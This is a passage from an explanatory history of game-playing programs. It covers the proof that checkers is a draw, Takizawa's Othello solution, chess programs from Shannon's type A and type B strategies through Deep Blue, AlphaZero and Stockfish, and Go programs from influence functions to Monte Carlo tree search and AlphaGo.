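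The program could skip all of Black's other answers. Black may have a winning reply to 21-17, for example, but this would not change the value of 09-13, because White would play 22-17 and draw. Since no reply wins for White and 22-17 prevents Black from winning, 09-13 is a draw.

Black can then get at least a draw from the starting position. To finish the proof, the team had to show that none of Black's six other first moves wins, which required only one good White reply to each. Against five of the moves, they chose a reply that forces Black to capture, leaving a single line to search. Against 12-16 they could have done the same with 23-19, but human analysts thought that line was winning for Black, and early computer analysis supported this view. They chose 24-19 instead and searched all seven of Black's answers. This makes 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 openings, out of roughly 300 possible three-move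 sequences.

The proof showed that seven of the 19 openings are draws and one is a loss for Black. For the other eleven, it showed only that Black cannot win. IEEE Spectrum's *Checkers, Solved!* (2007) reported that all 19 end in draws, but the proof did not establish that and did not need to.

The program completed the last branches on 27 April 2007, and the team published the result in *Science* that July. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and the forward search examined roughly 10¹⁴ of them, or one in five million. The manager's tree contained about ten million positions, each the start of a search through about ten million more. By comparison, according to Schaeffer's slides, storing the result of every position would have taken about 10¹⁸ bytes of disk, and searching without databases would have taken at least 10²³ steps, on optimistic assumptions.

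### How the team looked for errors

A computation that runs for years on dozens of machines will contain faults, and the team had dealt with errors before. After the 1992 match they found and repaired mistakes in some of Chinook's endgame databases, including values on which the first game against Tinsley had depended. In 2001 Gil Dodgen and Ed Trice computed the same databases independently, and a comparison showed that a few thousand of Chinook's seven-piece results were still wrong. Those results had passed all of the team's own tests, because wrong values can be consistent with one another.

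While building the larger databases, the team checked every file copied over the network, and at least once a month a copy failed. They also spent about 40% of the running time confirming that new results agreed with each other and with the older ones. They considered independent recomputation the best test. By 2005, Ed Gilbert, who wrote another checkers program, had confirmed all of the nine-piece results and 30% of the ten-piece ones. In an interview with The Checker Maven, he described his finished database, which covers positions of up to ten pieces with no more than five on a side.

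The forward search also had problems. In August 2004 the team thought they had solved their first opening, the White Doctor, but an inspection showed that the program had dropped positions in which one side was seven or more checkers ahead. These were easy wins, but a proof has to include them, and adding them took until January 2005. Repeated positions could cause subtler errors. Repetition counts as a draw, so a position's value can depend on the moves that led to it, and a result saved on one path may be wrong on another. The team developed a new method to handle this. They also rechecked many of the results with a second solver, and found no disagreement between the White Doctor proof and 428 positions in a standard book.

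They also argued that a single wrong value 40 ply from the start would almost certainly not change the final result. That is convincing for a memory fault or a bad disk read, but less so for a programming error, which could affect many positions in the same way, so the independent checks matter more. Jaap van den Herik, a games researcher at Maastricht University who had seen the details, told Scientific American that the result was "close to 100 percent" certain.

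### What the proof leaves unknown

Checkers is only weakly solved. The proof guarantees either side a draw from the normal starting position, but it may not contain a winning reply when the opponent blunders. The databases can supply one late in the game, but they don't record how many moves a win takes, so a program could hold a won position and make no progress toward winning. In one ten-piece ending, the longest win takes 279 ply.

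Tournament players also rarely start from the normal position. They choose the first three moves at random, because otherwise too many games end in draws. In a news report on the proof, Kenneth Chang counted 21 solved openings out of the 156 then in use. Nobody had shown how perfect play ends in the rest. A strong solution would need results for all 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and in 2007 Schaeffer had no technology that could store them.

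The proof does little to help players understand the game. Murray Campbell, a co-inventor of Deep Blue, pointed out that the solver can label a move as winning without showing why it wins.

### What was left of Samuel's method

Chinook chose moves the way Samuel's program did, by looking ahead and scoring positions with a weighted sum, but it searched much deeper. The first success in checkers was therefore on the path to superhuman play. However, Chinook dropped the learning, which had interested Samuel most. The team did not reject learning in general, and noted that automatic tuning had worked in Othello and backgammon.

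Samuel's rote learning was only a distant precursor of Chinook's databases. His program stored estimated scores for positions that had come up in play, while the databases hold an exact result for every position with up to a given number of pieces. Proof-number search was also new.

In the proof, Chinook's evaluation function decided only which positions to work on first, so a wrong score wasted computing time without affecting the result, whereas in a game it could lead to a loss. Samuel's approach, with more search and better knowledge, accounted for most of the progress toward playing checkers better than the best humans. It could not have proved that the game is a draw, because even a good estimate of a position's value does not establish the outcome with certainty.

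### Othello

The Alberta team expected Othello to be the next popular game to be solved. Players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. Othello has an estimated 10²⁸ positions, about 20 million times as many as checkers. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced that perfect play also leads to a draw in Othello.

Hiroki Takizawa, a researcher at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, relied on alpha-beta search and built no endgame databases. He listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting mirror images as one, and used an existing Othello program, Edax, to predict their results. From these he picked 2,587 whose predicted results, if correct, would make the starting position a draw. To confirm those results, he used a modified version of Edax to solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares.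 The program searched some 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, about 15,000 times as many as the forward search in checkers.

Takizawa describes the result as "just above the criteria" for a weak solution. His software never loses, but in some positions it needs a great deal of computing to find its move, and he does not guarantee that it will take advantage of a blunder. His *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024) defines a stricter standard, which also requires a program to play perfectly after any mistake by its opponent. He has met that standard only for Othello on a six-by-six board.

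The draw on Othello's full board has weaker support than the one in checkers. Computational Complexity (2023), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted soon after the announcement that nobody had refereed or independently verified the work. *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか* (2024), an article in a Japanese computing magazine, reported that this was still true in March 2024. Takizawa replies that most of the calculations ran on machines with error-correcting memory, that a stray fault would be very unlikely to overturn the draw, and that he has published his code and data so that anyone can check them. These are good reasons to expect the result to hold, but Chinook's seven-piece databases also passed all their builders' tests before outsiders found the error in them.

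## Chess: from Shannon's design to Deep Blue and today's engines

Chess programs eventually beat the best humans much as Chinook did, with a deep search and a hand-tuned scoring formula. But for about fifteen years, most designers preferred programs that examined only the moves a good player would consider. The mathematician Claude Shannon described both approaches in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), before any computer had played the game.

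Shannon saw no practical use in a chess program, but he hoped it would help with other problems, such as translating languages and orchestrating a melody. Chess suited the purpose because its rules and goal are exact, and because people generally think that playing it well requires thought. He promised only a "tolerably good" game. Edgar Allan Poe had argued that the Mechanical Turk, a touring chess automaton, must be a fraud because it sometimes lost, and a real machine would always win. The Turk did have a player hidden inside, but Shannon pointed out that Poe was wrong to assume that a machine that always wins is as easy to design as one that wins occasionally.

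### Shannon's two strategies

Shannon's example of an evaluation function was a weighted sum of differences between White and Black:

f = 200k + 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for the number White has minus the number Black has: k for kings, q for queens, r for rooks, b for bishops, n for knights, p for pawns, w for weak pawns (Shannon distinguished three kinds) and m for legal moves. The king's weight of 200 exceeds everything else combined, so checkmate always outweighs any other advantage. If White has given up a bishop for two pawns and has one more weak pawn and six more legal moves than Black, the position scores −3 + 2 − 0.5 + 0.6 = −0.9, or nearly a pawn in Black's favour.

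Shannon's "type A" strategy applies minimax to every sequence of moves up to a fixed depth. He thought a program using it would be slow and weak. Three moves by each side lead to about 10⁹ positions, which would take more than 16 minutes to evaluate at a million a second, a speed he considered very optimistic. The program would also stop at the same depth everywhere, even in the middle of an exchange of queens.

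The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud, and in one experiment a master considered 44 positions along 16 lines of play. Shannon's type B strategy imitated this selective search in two ways. The program would follow forceful lines until the position was quiet, going at least two moves deep and at most ten. It would also rate each move before examining it, giving high ratings to checks, captures and attacks, and require higher ratings as it went deeper. Shannon warned that this screening must not discard moves that only look bad, such as one that leaves a piece where the opponent can capture it.

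A program can adopt the first change without the second, and most of the successful ones did.

### Programs that chose plausible moves

Alex Bernstein, a programmer and chess player at IBM, had a type B program running on an IBM 704 by 1957. It worked through a list of questions, such as whether its king was in check and whether it could win material, until it had seven moves to examine. It repeated this for each reply, to a depth of four ply. That gave 7⁴ = 2,401 positions to score, compared with about 810,000 for a full search.

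AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) places the program at about 800 on the Elo scale, roughly a human beginner's level, but acknowledges that it found no transparent sources for ratings this early. On the Elo scale, the gap d between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's share of the points:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points predicts 76% of the points, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%.

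The best of the selective programs was Mac Hack VI, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT in 1966 and 1967. According to *MacHack Attack*, he had it playing within a week and spent the next few months adding features. It examined up to 15 moves at each of the first two ply, nine at each of the next two, and seven at the fifth, a number implied by the article's figure of 127,575 for the size of a five-ply tree. Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack* credits it with the first use in chess of a transposition table, which stores positions the search has already scored so that the program doesn't search them again when a different order of moves leads to them. Samuel had done something similar in checkers, though mainly to carry scores from one game to the next.

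Mac Hack was the first program to play in human tournaments and earn a rating. In *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, a review of Greenblatt's paper, Kuck (1968) called Mac Hack the first program to play creditable amateur tournament chess and noted that it had won a class D trophy in Massachusetts. Class D covers ratings from 1200 to 1399, well below those of strong club players.

Mac Hack VI beat Hubert Dreyfus in 1967 in a game that lasted 37 moves (*Mac Hack VI (Computer)*). Dreyfus, who had made much of a ten-year-old's victory over an earlier program, called himself a rank amateur (*The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated*, 2017). The newsletter of an AI researchers' group ran a headline about the ten-year-old that ended "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), the historian of computing Nathan Ensmenger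 calls the loss irrelevant to Dreyfus's larger critique.

### Why searching every move won

A match played by telegraph gave an early sign that searching every move worked better than searching only plausible ones. The American program, developed by Alan Kotok and John McCarthy, considered only plausible moves, while the Soviet program, from the Institute for Theoretical and Experimental Physics in Moscow, searched them all. The Soviet program won 3–1 over nine months in 1967, according to the Computer History Museum's photograph caption *John McCarthy, artificial intelligence pioneer, playing chess at Stanford's IBM 7090*.

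Northwestern University's program, by Larry Atkin and David Slate, switched from Shannon's type B strategy, which searches only selected moves, to type A, which searches every move. Ensmenger writes that programmers almost completely abandoned type B after Chess 4.0 won the first American computer championships. But Chess Programming Wiki's *Chess (Program)* records that the program was already unbeaten while it still selected moves, which it did up to version 3.6. Atkin and Slate rewrote it as a type A program in 1973 because the old code had become almost impossible to maintain. So the top programs dropped type B partly because its best-known users found it hard to work with.

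There was also a numerical case for searching every legal move. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search would have to score 1,079 positions in Mac Hack's five-ply tree, compared with 27,899, or about 26 times as many, in a five-ply search of all 30 legal moves. Each extra ply multiplies the work by about 5.5 (the square root of 30), so on the same computer a full search is about two ply shallower. But it considers every move within its depth, whereas a selective program can discard the right move at any ply. If its generator keeps the right move 95% of the time, it keeps all the right moves along a five-ply line only 77% (0.95⁵) of the time. Strong opponents exploit these omissions, and a faster computer does not fix them if the generator still discards the same moves.

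Ensmenger adds practical reasons. Minimax was easy to program, and Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes in 1976. Programmers could change the evaluation function without breaking the rest, and every faster computer made the program stronger. Ensmenger calls this scaling linear, which is misleading because steady gains in depth need exponentially more speed, about 5.5 times as much for each extra ply.

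Ken Thompson, who had co-created the Unix operating system, and Joe Condon applied the idea in hardware at Bell Labs. Their machine, Belle, had circuits that generated moves and scored positions, and it searched eight ply deep. Accounts differ on whether Belle or Cray Blitz was the first program to reach a master's rating. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* put Cray Blitz first, in 1981, with Belle soon after. At Carnegie Mellon University, a group that included Feng-hsiung Hsu put a move generator on a single chip. Their machine, Deep Thought, searched about 700,000 positions a second, and in 1988 it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in tournament play.

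| Program | Search | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program, 1957 | 7 moves at each of 4 ply | about 800 |
| Mac Hack VI, 1967 | 7 to 15 moves at each of 5 ply | class D trophy |
| Chess 4.7, 1978 | every move | about 2000; beat the international master David Levy in one game of six |
| Belle, early 1980s | every move, 8 ply | master, 2200 or above |
| Deep Thought, 1988–89 | every move, with extensions | above 2500 over 25 games |

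The early 800 is only a guess, and the rest are American ratings, which tend to run somewhat higher than international ones.

### What one more ply is worth

In 1982 Thompson measured how much searching deeper improved play by matching copies of Belle that were identical except that one searched a ply deeper. In 100 games, at depths from three to eight ply, the deeper copy gained an average of 246 rating points per ply. He and Condon then played every version from four to nine ply against every other, 300 games in all, and the average gain was 217 points. The gains seemed to shrink at greater depths, once the program's rating passed about 2000.

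The first figure fits a rule of thumb from the 1970s that each doubling of a program's speed adds 100 rating points. If searching one ply deeper takes 5.5 times as much computation, it requires about two and a half doublings of speed, which would add roughly 250 points.

Thompson's matches were short, however. In one of them, the five-ply Belle scored 14.5 out of 20 against the four-ply version, a gain of 168 rating points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 points to about 430. In *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, Heinz (2000) reviewed seven such experiments and concluded that none could establish whether the gains were steady or shrinking. He estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games.

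Ernst Heinz, then at MIT, played 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a strong commercial program.

| Depths compared | Games | Deeper version won | Drew | Lost | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 ply | 3,000 | 56.2% | 30.5% | 13.3% | 159 |
| 7 and 6 | 3,000 | 54.8% | 35.5% | 9.7% | 169 |
| 8 and 7 | 3,000 | 48.6% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 137 |
| 9 and 8 | 2,500 | 43.7% | 45.3% | 11.0% | 118 |
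| 10 and 9 | 1,050 | 41.3% | 48.5% | 10.2% | 112 |
| 11 and 10 | 1,050 | 38.5% | 51.3% | 10.2% | 101 |
| 12 and 11 | 1,050 | 35.7% | 52.4% | 11.9% | 84 |

The gain per ply halved between 7 and 12 ply. As depth increased, the deeper version won fewer games but did not lose more, because the shallower version was good enough to draw. Heinz acknowledged that the results could be particular to Fritz. A match between two copies of one program also may not predict results against other opponents.

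Searching deeper still changed a program's choice of move. Robert Hyatt and Monty Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 ply, and at each ply from 9 to 14 it switched to a new best move about 15% to 17% of the time. The moves chosen at greater depths were evidently worth fewer points than those chosen at shallower depths.

A ply is also no longer a fixed unit. One programmer in the forum thread *Computer Chess Strength* estimated that an extra ply now adds about 50 points and often takes less than twice the time, because programs skip much more of the tree. That is one person's estimate, but it explains why later figures for the gain per ply look so much smaller than Thompson's.

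### Deep Blue

Hsu and his colleagues Murray Campbell and Thomas Anantharaman moved to IBM in 1989 and 1990. They planned early on to build a machine with 1,000 chess processors that would play Kasparov by 1992, but this proved too ambitious for three people. In February 1996, in Philadelphia, their machine Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2. The team then redesigned the chip to hold more chess knowledge and more than doubled the number of chips. Deep Blue won the rematch 3.5–2.5 in New York in May 1997.

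The 1997 Deep Blue was an IBM supercomputer with 30 nodes and 16 chess chips per node, or 480 chips. Hsu (1999) reports in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. At that rate, the whole machine would search about a billion. In play it searched 100 to 200 million, because the ordinary processors could not keep every chip supplied with work. Software on those processors searched the first part of the tree and passed positions near the bottom to the chips, which searched the last few ply and scored the results.

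Hsu cared more about fitting as much evaluation as possible on each chip than about speed. The evaluation included the rules of thumb in chess books and terms that dealt with known weaknesses of computer players. It had about 8,000 features, and the team set most of their weights by hand with help from grandmasters. The chip computed the large, simple terms first and the slower ones only when they could affect the choice of move.

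Deep Blue searched every move to a basic depth and then extended selected lines. If one move was far better than all the alternatives, the program searched it more deeply because the line depended on it. It also kept a credit for each side along a line of play. Forcing moves and forced replies earned credit, and when a side had enough, the program searched that line more deeply. In three minutes the basic search reached about 12 ply, and on forcing lines the program could look as far as 40. Thompson had estimated that a machine searching 12 or 13 ply would be strong enough to compete for the world title.

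In Shannon's terms, Deep Blue was a type A program that had adopted the first half of type B. It followed forceful lines to quiet positions, but it did not use a preliminary judgement of plausibility to remove moves from the basic search.

Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three, but six games are far too few to show that it was the better player. IBM took it apart soon afterwards, so nobody could test it further. Better evidence came from programs on ordinary computers. When Vladimir Kramnik, who had succeeded Kasparov as champion, prepared for a match planned for 2001, he analysed the 1997 games with Fritz on a laptop and was shocked to find that it played better than Deep Blue. In 2006 he lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, which ran on a PC, without winning a game. AI Impacts puts the time from beginner's level to superhuman play at about 49 years, which would end in 2006 if counted from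 Bernstein's program.

In 1999, Hsu suggested that a faster chess chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion. Desktop computers later did so without a chess chip, through faster processors and better software.

### The case against computer chess

John McCarthy, who had helped found AI and computer chess, was disappointed. He wrote in *Science* in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. The result would have been some science, but "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

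Researchers liked to call chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used as a simple test case. Choosing the fruit fly encouraged work on heredity and led to the neglect of embryology, and Ensmenger argues that chess, and minimax in particular, had a similar effect on AI. Tournaments rewarded deep search, so programmers concentrated on it and gave up methods that might have applied to other problems, which produced stronger programs but little theory.

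One criticism of chess programs is that they revealed little about human thought, and few of Deep Blue's defenders would dispute it. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had wanted a program that made good moves for the right reasons, but Deep Blue does not resemble a human player, who examines few lines and relies heavily on recognising patterns. After one of Deep Blue's earlier games against Kasparov, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as people can fly without flapping wings. Shannon had expected this difference, and wrote that programmers should match the strategy to the computer's strengths rather than design it in their own image.

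The other claim, that chess drew AI research away from better subjects, is much harder to prove. Ensmenger shows that selective programs disappeared from chess and quotes researchers who regretted it, but he does not measure how much money or effort chess took from other work. He also describes rule-based expert systems and statistical inference as separate approaches within AI, so the field was not limited to game search. By his account, chess may have helped AI in the 1970s, when a critical British report led to funding cuts and chess was one of the few subjects where researchers could show progress every year.

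Shannon hoped that work on chess would lead to machine translation, but the search programs did not lead to it. Minimax requires exact rules and an opponent with opposite aims, and translation has neither.

Ensmenger also wrote that computer chess, unlike the fruit fly, had not found a second use in research. Geneticists had gone on to study wild populations with the fruit fly, and six years after Ensmenger wrote, researchers found a new use for chess as well.

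### AlphaZero and neural evaluation

In December 2017 the London company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing itself. The same method worked for Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero had no opening library and no human-written formula for scoring positions. Its neural network, a large formula whose weights are set by training, took a position and produced a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result.

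AlphaZero chose its moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a search tree from many sampled continuations. Each sample followed one line from the current position, favouring moves to which the network gave a high probability and that had done well in earlier samples. At the first position not yet in the tree, the network estimated the result, and the program averaged that estimate into the value of every position along the line. After many samples, it played the move it had examined most often. Training then adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the results of the games.

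DeepMind reported that AlphaZero passed Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised processors. In a 100-game match, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 while searching about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected that Stockfish had played with a fixed minute per move, little memory and no opening library. In 2018 DeepMind published the results of a longer match under fairer conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest.

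AlphaZero succeeded with the part of type B that programmers had abandoned in the 1970s. Its network's move probabilities serve the same purpose as Shannon's preliminary rating, but the network learned them from millions of games, whereas Bernstein and Greenblatt had to write rules. The probabilities also guide the search without ruling moves out, so the program can still examine a low-probability move later. Shannon had considered letting a program adjust its own formula but thought the methods of his day impractical.

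Stockfish, a free program that volunteers maintain, has scored positions with a small neural network since version 12, in September 2020, while keeping alpha-beta search. One move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program updates the first stage of the calculation instead of repeating it, which makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. The developers first trained the network on positions that the program had already scored by searching ahead. Samuel had used the same kind of target for his checkers formula in the 1950s. In 2023 the developers removed the hand-written evaluation.

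Stockfish is also selective, but it uses shallow searches to decide what to skip, whereas Mac Hack judged moves at first sight. It first searches most moves to a reduced depth and searches them more deeply only if they turn out better than expected. In some positions it also tests what would happen if it passed its turn, and skips the full search if its position would still be very good. Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* describes today's programs as closer to type A, with some characteristics of type B.

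By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, according to AI Impacts, while the highest rating any human has reached is 2882. With a lead of 676 points, the program would be expected to score about 98% against that player. This figure is approximate because programs get their ratings almost entirely from games against other programs. Engines have improved since then, and in exhibitions against strong players they usually start without one of their pieces.

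### Why chess remains unsolved

Exact solutions in chess began with the endgame, as they did in checkers. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that could win with a king and rook against a king from any position. In the 1980s Ken Thompson computed endgame databases by working backward from checkmate. Since 2018 players have been able to look up the result of every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. There are about 424 trillion such positions, and the compressed tables take up about 18 terabytes. One win takes 549 moves, and no human could be expected to find it.

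That is about ten times as many positions as the checkers databases hold, but a far smaller share of the game. Shannon estimated that chess has about 10⁴³ possible positions, so the chess databases cover roughly one in 2 × 10²⁸, compared with one in 13 million for checkers.

The number of possible chess games does not show that chess can't be solved, because many different games pass through the same position and a proof can skip most positions. Ensmenger argues that nobody will ever solve chess because there are more possible games than any computer could examine. Shannon calculated that there are 10¹²⁰, which would take over 10⁹⁰ years to examine at a million a second. But Samuel made a similar calculation for checkers and got 10²¹ centuries, and the Alberta team still solved checkers.

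The number of positions gives a fairer estimate. The forward search in checkers examined about 10¹⁴ positions, or about 4,500 times the square root of the total number. With the same multiple, a chess proof would examine about 4,500 × √10⁴³, or roughly 10²⁵ positions. Deep Blue, at 200 million positions a second, would need over two billion years. The search Takizawa reported for Othello was about nine million times smaller than this chess estimate. The true figure for chess could be a thousand times larger or smaller, since pieces leave the board more slowly than in checkers and a search would take longer to reach the databases.

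A program that only has to win games can ignore most of this work, because errors that no opponent can exploit cost it nothing.

Shannon proved that White can always get at least a draw in a variant of chess where players may pass. If White has a winning move at the start, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black then faces the same position in mirror image and has no winning move either. The argument fails in real chess, where a player must move even if every move makes the position worse.

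Most players expect perfect play to lead to a draw. Shannon thought so in 1950, partly because 25 of the 34 games in the 1927 world championship match were drawn. Heinz's experiment is consistent with this view, since the share of draws rose from 31% to 52% as the programs searched deeper.

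## Go: decades of weak programs before superhuman play

Like checkers and chess, Go has exact rules, no hidden information and a clear winner. These properties were not enough for deep search and a scoring formula to work, and Go programs remained far behind chess programs even as hardware got faster. In August 1998, fifteen months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, one of the strongest Go programs in the world started a game with 29 extra stones on the board and lost to an amateur.

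In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is permanently safe because the opponent can never fill both. When the players are unequal, the weaker one starts with extra stones, rarely more than nine.

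The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that Go would be harder to program than chess because its principles were "more qualitative and mysterious".

### Programs built on influence and patterns

The first Go program may have been one D. Lefkovitz wrote in 1960, according to *Computer Go*, a survey by Bouzy and Cazenave (2001). Albert Zobrist, a doctoral student at the University of Wisconsin, wrote the first one to beat a person, an absolute beginner, in about 1968. Zobrist's *Complex Preprocessing for Pattern Recognition* described the program as playing "at a human level", but this was true only in the sense that it could beat an absolute beginner.

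Zobrist treated the board as a picture, and his paper also covers his program for recognising hand-printed characters. In the Go program, each stone spread influence over the points around it, positive for Black and negative for White, and the influence weakened with distance. The program summed the influence at each point to estimate which side controlled it.

Most later programs kept such a function, but the formulas varied. Go Intellect halved a stone's influence with each step, while Many Faces of Go divided it by the distance. Suppose a point is four steps from each of three black stones and two steps from one white stone. Halving gives Black about 0.19 and White 0.25, so White controls the point. Dividing by the distance gives Black 0.75 and White 0.5, so Black controls it. Neither formula accounts for whether any of those stones is about to be captured.

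In the late 1970s Bruce Wilcox wrote the first program that played better than an absolute beginner. It divided the board into zones and analyzed groups of stones. Goliath won the Ing Cup, the main annual contest for Go programs, from 1989 to 1991. It used a large store of patterns to suggest moves in typical situations. By the late 1990s the best programs combined influence, groups and patterns with many small searches to see whether a player could capture or connect particular stones. One of them, Handtalk, received a Japanese diploma at 3 kyu, a few grades below 1 dan, the lowest expert rank.

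The diploma overstated how well these programs did against people who knew them. In 1998, a few months before it won the Ing Cup, David Fotland's Many Faces of Go lost by six points with a 29-stone handicap to Martin Müller, a Go programmer and 6-dan amateur. In *Two Representative Computer Go Games*, Müller (2001) writes that most of the program's moves were reasonable, but that it spent too many trying to rescue a corner group with only one eye. It later lost a second group whose two eyes looked safe but depended on each other. He thought its main mistake was to fight a stronger player on even terms when it could have protected its lead with slow, safe moves.

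Müller's game was not a fluke. According to Müller, in *Computer Go Game Records*, the professional Janice Kim had beaten Handtalk after giving it 25 stones. Handtalk's record also shows how much an opponent could gain by studying a program. In 1995, with 13 stones, it beat two of three young trainee professionals who had played it only once before. In 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a much weaker player at 5 kyu, gave it 20 stones and won, after playing it many times to find its weaknesses. The website computer-go.info, which lists matches between people and Go programs, estimates that such practice could be worth nine stones or more.

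### Why the methods of chess failed

Go's branching factor of about 250 makes a deep search take far more computation than in chess, but Bouzy and Cazenave concluded that the biggest obstacle was the evaluation function. They pointed to Go on a nine-by-nine board. By the estimates they used, this smaller game has about 10⁴⁰ positions and chess has 10⁵⁰, yet programs still played the small game weakly when Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

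A simple evaluation function is easy to write. It adds 1 for each black stone and each empty point with only black neighbours, and subtracts 1 for each white stone and each empty point with only white neighbours. This gives the right result once the players have filled in the whole board, but people stop long before that, when both can see who controls what. On the full-size board, games between people last about 250 moves. A program that uses the simple count needs about 720 moves to reach a position that it scores correctly, which is further than any search could look ahead.

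To score an unfinished position, a program has to determine which groups are dead. Bouzy and Cazenave's program classified a group as dead if it had too few eyes, too little room to expand, no friendly group to connect with and no weak enemy group nearby to capture. The program then reassigned the dead group to the opponent, merged it with the opponent's neighbouring groups and checked again, because the change could affect whether other groups were dead. Wrongly classifying a 20-point group as dead put the score off by 40, since each point changed from +1 to −1.

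A Go program needed a small search to check whether two strings of stones were connected, so it had to search to score even one position. A chess program adds up a few features to score a position and can score millions during a search.

Alpha-beta search succeeded on parts of the game. Thomas Wolf's program Gotools used it to decide whether an enclosed group could survive, and solved problems meant for 5-dan amateurs. It could handle only completely enclosed groups with 13 or fewer empty points, which seldom occur in real games.

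### Sampling games at random

A program can avoid the evaluation function by playing the game to the end with random moves and counting the result. Random players don't stop early, so they reach the positions where the simple count is right. The program can play thousands of these games, called playouts, after each of its possible moves and choose the move with the best average. In their survey, Bouzy and Cazenave called this approach surprisingly effective, because a very simple program using it had beaten much more complex ones on the nine-by-nine board.

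However, a plain average of playout results can be badly wrong. Suppose a move wins against nine of the opponent's ten replies and loses to the tenth. Random playouts will give it a win rate of about 90%, but a competent opponent will find the tenth reply.

In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom described a way to combine playouts with a search tree, which he named Monte Carlo tree search. Each sample follows a line through the tree, as in AlphaZero's later search. Unlike AlphaZero, the program then plays random moves from the first new position to the end of the game and records the result for every position along the line. The program chooses promising replies more and more often, so if a move is bad because the opponent has one good reply, that reply soon gets most of the samples and the move's average falls.

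In the same year Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for choosing moves within the tree. They adapted it from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines and must divide his money between the one that has paid best and others he has hardly tried. Their method, UCT, chooses the move with the highest value of

w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is the number of those samples that the player to move won, N is the number of samples from the position as a whole, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves it has seldom tried. With 100 samples and c = 1, the calculation might look like this:

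| Move | Tried | Won | w/n | √(ln 100 / n) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 1.08 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst record, because ten samples are too few to rule it out. If C then loses four times in a row, its total drops to 0.86 and the program moves on to B. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with enough samples, this procedure settles on the same move as a full minimax search. The procedure needs only the rules and a way to tell who has won, not an evaluation function.

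Coulom's program Crazy Stone won the nine-by-nine event at the 2006 Computer Olympiad. MoGo, a French program that used UCT, beat a professional on the small board in 2008. By early 2009 the best programs were six or seven stones stronger than GNU Go, which was about as good as any program without playouts. computer-go.info records how far the handicap fell on the full board:

| Date | Program | Professional opponent | Stones given to the program | Result for the program |
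|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | MoGoTW, a version of MoGo | Catalin Taranu | 7 | Won |
| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi | 5 | Won |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya | 4 | Won |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda | 4 | Won |
| March 2015 | Crazy Stone | Chikun Cho | 3 | Lost |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | Fan Hui | 0 | Won 5–0 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 0 | Won 4–1 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo | Ke Jie | 0 | Won 3–0 |

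The early results are single games against players of different strengths, so they give only a rough picture. Still, progress seems to have slowed at a handicap of about four stones between 2012 and 2015, before DeepMind's AlphaGo won without one.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network. One, the policy network, gave a probability for each move in a position. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, until it could predict the player's move 57% of the time. They then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. As in AlphaZero, the search mostly sampled moves with high probabilities.

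AlphaGo's value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. Programmers had spent thirty years trying to write such an evaluation function for Go by hand. DeepMind instead trained the network on millions of positions from games that the program had played against itself, each labelled with the game's final result. When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo averaged the network's estimate with the result of one fast playout.

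Fan Hui, the European champion, beat MoGo 2–1 on the nine-by-nine board in 2009, when the full game was still far beyond any program. Six years later AlphaGo won all five games of its match against him on the full board. Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, won one game of five against AlphaGo.

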